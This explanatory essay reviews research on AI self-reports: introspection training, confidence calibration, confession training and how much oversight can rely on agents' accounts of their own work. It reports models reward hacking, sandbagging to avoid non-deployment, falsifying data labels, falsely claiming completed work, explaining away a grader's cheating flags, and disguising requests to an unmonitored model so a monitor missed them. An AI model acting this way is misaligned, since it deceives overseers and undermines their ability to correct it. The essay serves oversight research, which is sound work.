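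A high score doesn't show that the model reads its own routing, because the router's choice depends on the context as well as the word, and a model might learn to predict that choice from the context. Geiping's near-tie test uses the fact that computers round numbers slightly differently when they process a text alone than when they process it in a batch. If two experts are almost tied, the rounding can change which one comes first even though the text is the same. A model that read its routing perfectly would still name the expert that came first. The trained model named one of the two tied experts, but its choice between them was about as accurate as chance.

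The test may be too strict. This model runs four experts at a time, so both tied experts usually run with nearly equal weight, and their order has almost no effect that the model could detect. When another experiment overrode the routing, the models trained in both stages still named the top expert more often than chance, but not when the replacement was a random expert, which is the hardest case to guess from context. Overriding the routing can also damage the computation that produces the report. The evidence that these reports depend on the routing is therefore incomplete. Training an outside model to predict the same choices would be a useful comparison.

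### Rewarding accurate confidence

For confidence, the right answer is the outcome, which any training on solvable tasks already provides. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, rewarded models for the confidence they stated in an answer, using the Brier score, on which honest reporting does best. With c for the stated confidence and y for the outcome, a reward of this kind is

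r = 1 − (c − y)²

A reward based on the absolute difference, 1 − |c − y|, encourages the model to exaggerate its confidence. When the true chance of being right is 0.7, the expected reward is 0.3 + 0.4c, so the model does best by stating 100%.

Even the Brier reward creates an incentive to fail on purpose. A model that honestly states its chance p of success has an expected reward of 1 − p(1 − p), which is highest when the outcome is certain. If its chance is 50%, its expected reward is 0.75, but it would receive the full 1 by failing on purpose and stating 0%. Adding one point for success removes this incentive, because an honest model's expected total is then 1 + p², which increases with p.

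*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) combines the two rewards to train agents that take many steps. At every step the agent states how likely the whole attempt is to succeed, and the final outcome determines the score for each statement. In initial experiments using recordings of earlier attempts, a small Qwen2.5 agent's confidence became much better at separating successes from failures. The last column of the table gives the AUROC of a predictor that uses only how far the attempt has run and how long the agent's output is.

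| Task | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step count and length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Text adventures | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Online shopping | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

On two of the three tasks, the trained agent did worse than a predictor with no access to its confidence. This is likely because an agent stops when it succeeds but keeps going when it is stuck, so a late step probably belongs to a failure. An agent could therefore score well by lowering its confidence over time. When the researcher removed what step count and length could predict, the trained confidence still had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained confidence was close to chance, so the training did teach the agent something beyond those two cues.

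The second round trained agents on live household tasks and compared only the first three steps of each attempt, where the step count does not help predict the outcome. Four versions of the reward raised the AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agents improved even at the first step, before they had seen any result of their actions. They had learned to recognise sooner which tasks they tend to fail, but did not detectably improve at telling a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task. On text adventures, agents did improve modestly at telling such attempts apart, but only in the early steps.

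Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of this improvement came from the agents learning that they usually fail. Only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agents' average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

### Does self-prediction make a network easier to read?

A network trained to predict itself can lower its error by becoming a better predictor or by becoming easier to predict. A more predictable network might also be easier for researchers to understand. Geiping takes this hypothesis from *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modelling in Neural Systems* (Premakumar and colleagues, 2026) and tests it on the models trained in proprioception.

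Linear probes recovered information from the hidden states about as accurately after training as before. There was some reason to expect a change, because the routing and the other reported quantities changed considerably during training. The result at least eases the worry that a model might learn to report on itself in ways that hide its workings from others.

Geiping's null result comes from models that were already fully trained before they were trained to predict themselves. A network trained to predict itself from the beginning might be organised differently. Probes would also not detect a change that made it easier to follow how the network gets from one step to the next.

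### How far the training spreads

Geiping also provides one of the more direct tests of whether checkable self-knowledge spreads. The table compares the main model before training with two versions that completed both training stages. One learned to answer questions about its next-token probabilities, and the other learned to answer all 12 kinds of question.

| Test | Before training | Trained on next-token probabilities | Trained on all 12 kinds |
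|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score (MASK) | 76.3 | 77.6 | 77.9 |
| Correct predictions of its own behaviour | 41.3% | 38.4% | 39.9% |
| AUROC of confidence on trivia | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Planted concepts detected | 0% | 20.6% | 11.5% |
| False alarms about planted concepts | 0% | 34.9% | 8.0% |

Training barely changed the models' honesty. Results on other tests of truthfulness and faithfulness also stayed broadly the same, but there were some side effects. For example, trivia accuracy fell from 68.5% to 39.0% in a version trained on predictions from earlier layers. Models that had learned to state the uncertainty of their next-token probabilities were no better at judging whether a trivia answer was right, although the two tasks look closely related. They also didn't become better at predicting their own behaviour.

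This doesn't refute Perez and Long, who imagined training on a broad variety of questions, along with a strong general tendency to give true answers. Geiping's 12 kinds of question all concern technical details of a fairly small model. But the result fits with others. Hase and Potts found that training models to disclose hints did not help with more general changes to a question, and in the CHIVE experiments, models learned to predict their behaviour without learning to explain it usefully. Plunkett and colleagues and Guo and colleagues found wider transfer, but only to new cases of the same kind of question.

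### Learning to sound introspective

The last two rows of that table show a different danger. After training on its next-token probabilities, the model reported planted concepts far more often than before, but it reported them even more often when none had been planted. It had apparently become more likely to make claims about its inner workings, but no better at checking them. Anyone who counted only the hits would have wrongly concluded that the model had gained an introspective ability.

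Training directly on planted concepts avoids this failure. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, trained DeepSeek-7B on 40 concepts, adding each concept's vector to the hidden state of a single token at the end of the prompt. The model learned to reply "I detect an injected thought about" the concept, or to deny detecting anything when there was no injection. Before training, it almost always failed. Afterwards, at the weakest injection strength, it detected and named 17 of 20 concepts it had not seen in training. It gave no false alarms in 60 trials without an injection, though 40 of those involved concepts from the training set.

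At the highest strength, the model still detected 95% of injections but named only 55% of the concepts correctly, partly because it got stuck repeating "I detect". This is still much better than the roughly 20% that Claude Opus 4.1 achieved without such training. The model's success on new concepts shows that it had learned more than a list of vectors and their names.

The model may not have learned to introspect. Singh and colleagues excluded models trained this way from their own tests because fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity. The sentence "I detect an injected thought" was in the training data, so the model's use of it is not evidence that the model recognises the state as its own. Fonseca Rivera accepts that sophisticated pattern-matching could produce the same results. The training examples also contrasted injections only with ordinary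 prompts, so the model was not trained to distinguish tampering from text that puts it in an unusual state.

When nobody can check a model's self-reports, the main question is whether training has taught it to report accurately or only to imitate accurate reports. The same question arises when a model is trained to confess its misbehaviour, since it may learn what a confession sounds like faster than it learns when to confess. Perez and Long recommend testing whether a model's reports stay consistent across contexts, whether they hold up against contrary evidence, and whether plausible internal states cause them. The last test is the hardest to pass by imitation, because a model can learn to repeat an answer consistently whatever its internal state.

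## Self-reports in the oversight of AI systems

A developer most needs a model's own account of its conduct when nobody can check that conduct directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to give such an account. After GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, answers a user, a system message prompts it to produce a second output about that answer, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, including unstated ones, judges whether the answer met each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgement calls.

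During training, a separate judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the main answer. If an admission lowered that reward, training would teach the model not to confess. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the OpenAI team, compares this setup to a tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by cheating.

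Barak and colleagues argue that under this arrangement honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it properly and a 50% chance of successful reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the developers intended. The model is then more likely to get a high score by cheating. If it denies the cheating in its confession, it might fool the judge half the time. But it can instead admit the cheating and point to the code that does it, which is easy to verify. Honesty is more likely than denial to earn the reward as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

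OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write letters whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting these failures. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet the model came to admit nearly all of its failures. It also reported accurately when it had met the word counts, so it was not just confessing every time. But OpenAI did not repeat the experiment without rewarding confessions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that reward.

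In a small independent replication with Qwen3-8B, confessions also became more honest with training, although the prompt had to ask for the word counts that made the cheating possible. The confessions stayed honest when the prompt mentioned a demanding reviewer, but almost all confessions about failed answers became false when the prompt told the model to claim full compliance.

### What the 4.4% counts

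OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke scheming, reward hacking, made-up facts and broken instructions. Averaged over these tests, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then did not confess was 4.4%. This is a share of all runs, including those in which the model behaved well. The share of misbehaviour that the model fails to confess is

unconfessed share = (runs with unconfessed misbehaviour) / (runs with misbehaviour)

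The 4.4% is a share of all runs, so the proportion of misbehaviour that the model left out depends on how often it misbehaved. That proportion would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all runs, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the model confesses 95.6% of what it does wrong. It also doesn't show how often users would meet unconfessed misbehaviour, because ordinary tasks, unlike these tests, are not designed to provoke it.

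On most of the tests in the follow-up, training made the model more likely to state that it had failed an objective because of its misbehaviour, and less likely to say that it was unsure. The exception was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it gave fewer full confessions on this test. In most of the incomplete confessions, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but the missing reason is what distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure.

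More complete confessions may not mean that the model became more honest. OpenAI's researchers also examined failed confessions from before the training and found no deliberate omissions, so there may have been little dishonesty to remove. The training might mainly have made the model more thorough. That is useful, but we can infer little from it about a model that has a reason to lie.

### What a confession can leave out

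A model can't confess an error it hasn't noticed. According to OpenAI, almost all failures to confess came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. This suggests that the model was rarely trying to hide its mistakes, but a user may still act on one it doesn't report.

The argument for honesty also fails when the judge would rarely catch a denial. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge would catch a denial only 1% of the time. An honest account would be long and technical, and the judge would misunderstand and reject it 10% of the time. If the model earns one point when the judge accepts its report and nothing otherwise, denial earns 0.99 points on average and honesty 0.90, so training would favour denial.

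OpenAI's researchers reply that a model can't reliably predict what the judge will catch, and say they are exploring judges with more computing time than the model. They also want a heavy penalty for leaving things out. In this example, the penalty for a detected denial would have to exceed nine points, since a nine-point penalty gives 0.99 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.90. A penalty that large could make the model confess to things it had not done, unless the judge punished false confessions too.

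Confessions also answer a fixed set of questions, whereas a model's written reasoning may mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues compared monitors that could read a model's confession, its reasoning or both. In many tests, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though in some the confession helped. In many of the tests, the monitor had to judge whether a hint had influenced an answer, which a confession might not list because following a hint is not necessarily misconduct.

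Confessions work even when a model writes no reasoning. This matters more now that GPT-6 Astra reveals less in its reasoning than its predecessor did. Astra's system card, OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, mentions confessions only as a possible alternative to reading the reasoning.

### Training without knowing the truth

The confession judge rewards detailed accounts backed by evidence, and it can score them without being told whether the answer broke a rule. The method can therefore be used where no ground truth exists, and Barak and colleagues hope to apply it across all of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, not just in special safety exercises. But without independent labels, training can only teach the model to write accounts that the judge scores highly, and these are not always honest.

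Developers could also use self-reports to penalise cheating. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that this favours systems that misbehave and lie about it as well as honest systems that behave, since both avoid the penalty. Self-reports can also be wrong. In *HACKTRACE* (2026), a cheating score based on self-report averaged 0.30 for honest code that passed its tests, compared with 0.007 for a detector trained on labelled behaviour. A strong penalty based on the self-report score still held the share of cheating to 1.2%, compared with 0.3% for the detector, but it also penalised honest work heavily.

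Training a model to confess could in principle change its main answers too, because both come from the same weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by placing an honest persona in an adapter that stays off while the model writes its main answer. The paper also describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions became more likely to admit hidden goals, which is wider transfer than most self-report training has achieved.

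### Agents' accounts of their own work

An agent's closing message is also a self-report, and users often read it instead of the work. OpenAI counted false statements in Astra's final messages on coding tasks, including claims to have completed an action or verified a result. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements about four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't working, Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI had chosen the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it, so these comparisons don't show how often either model misleads its users.

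OpenAI also had both models continue, in a simulated setting, 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged less serious misbehaviour, such as overstated confidence or false claims of success, in 13.6% of Astra's runs and 19.5% of Sol's. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, which is less informative for Astra, so it may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

Anthropic's models seem to have improved too. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the system card for Claude Fable 5, the model gave dishonest summaries of its code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in the tests by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 often falsely claimed to have reviewed every file. The two tests measure different things, and a model that rarely makes one kind of false report can evidently still make another kind often.

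Outside evaluators have also found a model maintaining false reports under questioning. In a simulated research task from Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Apollo does not treat Astra's low rate as strong evidence of good behaviour, because in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

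A model's false account of its work can even lead overseers to distrust a check that is working. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests that tempt models to take forbidden shortcuts. When the grader flagged Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating, the model's description of its solution made the flags look like bugs in the grader. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the code differed from those in the description, and that the model had cheated. The results are tentative, but they show why an overseer shouldn't dismiss an alarm based on an agent's explanation without checking the agent's work.

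### How much a clean report is worth

Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks and breaks its instructions in 100 of them. It confesses 80% of the time when it has misbehaved, and falsely confesses 5% of the time when it has not. How likely is misbehaviour when it reports "I followed the instructions"? If m is the rate of misbehaviour, c the rate of confession and f the rate of false confession, Bayes' rule gives

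P(misbehaviour | clean report) = m(1 − c) / [m(1 − c) + (1 − m)(1 − f)]

The agent gives a clean report in 20 of the 100 bad runs and in 855 of the 900 good ones. The chance of misbehaviour after a clean report is therefore 20/875, or 2.3%, down from 10% before the report.

Now suppose the agent has a reason to hide what it did, and the confession rate falls to 10%. The table also includes an agent that never admits misbehaviour.

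| Agent | Confession rate | Clean reports after bad runs | Clean reports after good runs | Chance of misbehaviour after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason to hide | 80% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Reason to hide | 10% | 90 | 855 | 9.5% |
| Never admits misbehaviour | 0% | 100 | 855 | 10.5% |

A clean report from the agent with a reason to hide problems is almost no evidence that the run was good. In the last row, it is even slight evidence that the run was bad, because all the confessions come from good runs.

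An overseer usually doesn't know which kind of agent wrote the report. If there is a one-in-five chance that the agent has a reason to hide failures, the average confession rate is 66%, and the risk of an unconfessed failure after a clean report is 34/889, or 3.8%. Agents with a reason to hide account for 18 of those 34 expected failures. The confession rate on ordinary tests therefore matters less than whether it holds when the agent has something to gain by lying.

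Real rates of false confession vary a lot between models. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been true, since ordinary models do sometimes invent citations. If the false-confession rate in the first row of the table were 20%, the risk after a clean report would rise only from 2.3% to 2.7%. But there would be 180 false confessions for 80 true ones, so investigators would spend most of their time on runs where nothing had gone wrong.

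### Checks that can stand beside a self-report

Another check adds most when it catches misbehaviour that the self-report misses. Suppose the overseer of the agent with no reason to hide also inspects its logs, and the inspection catches 70% of misbehaviour with no false alarms. If it catches confessed and unconfessed misbehaviour equally well, six of the 20 hidden failures remain undetected, and the risk after a clean report and a clean log is 0.7%. If it catches only misbehaviour that the agent would confess anyway, the risk stays at 2.3%.

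| Check | What it can add | Failure it shares with self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Records of behaviour | Skipped files, tests that never ran, false claims of completion | Can miss the motive, as when an agent fails on purpose |
| Rerunning with changed inputs | Causes that the model does not know or will not name | Covers only the causes that somebody thinks to test |
| Readings of hidden states | Suspicions or plans that the model does not put into words | Can't find an error that the model has not registered |

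Records are most useful for checking claims about actions. If an agent says it ran the tests, a log of its commands can show whether it did. Records are much less useful for detecting sandbagging, because a deliberate wrong answer can look the same as an honest mistake. Transformer's coverage of Astra's launch quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

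Records can also contain the agent's own account of its actions. In one OpenAI experiment, Astra was instructed to send requests to an unmonitored copy of a model and to hide this from a monitor. Astra presented sending the requests there as a permitted test within genuine work. A monitor that could read Astra's reasoning and actions did not rate the change suspicious enough to flag, apparently because it relied on Astra's description.

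Rerunning a task with one input changed doesn't depend on the model's honesty or self-knowledge, as the experiments on explanations showed. But it can be expensive, and some actions, such as sending a real email, can't be repeated for an experiment. A model may also behave differently if it recognises the rerun as a test. In peralice's experiment, adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Behaviour records and confession rates from tests have the same weakness.

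Readings of hidden states might show when this is happening. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its behavioural tests, and a judge score how far the model's internal awareness of being tested had shaped its choices. In 43% of transcripts, the score was high enough to link awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Karvonen and colleagues found that the same kinds of tool did not help predict ordinary behaviour from a transcript, so a reading also needs to be confirmed by an experiment.

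### Relying on reports or following them up

Overseers have good reason to use self-reports more. They take little effort to collect, and a model can point to one broken rule in a long piece of work that an overseer would take hours to check. They can also cover intentions, which logs often can't. A confession about a finished answer should be easier to get right than a general self-description. Blandfort and Pawar found that in general self-descriptions, models understated their misuse of tools by 42 percentage points on average. And as models write down less of their reasoning, overseers will need other sources of information about what the models did and why.

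The case for treating self-reports only as leads is that an overseer can usually check a confession, but must judge a denial by how often the agent confesses in that situation when it has something to confess. Even an unreliable confession can save work, because it gives the overseer something specific to check, such as a sentence with the wrong number of words. Nobody has shown that confession rates measured on today's models would hold for a capable system with a strong reason to hide its behaviour.

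This seems enough reason to act on confessions after checking them, but not to drop other checks when a report is clean. A developer who wants to rely on clean reports can audit a random sample of them using evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Even if 100 audits find no misbehaviour, the true rate among clean reports could be about 3%, and higher if the audits miss some of it. That is too high for clean reports to replace audits of actions that could do serious damage.
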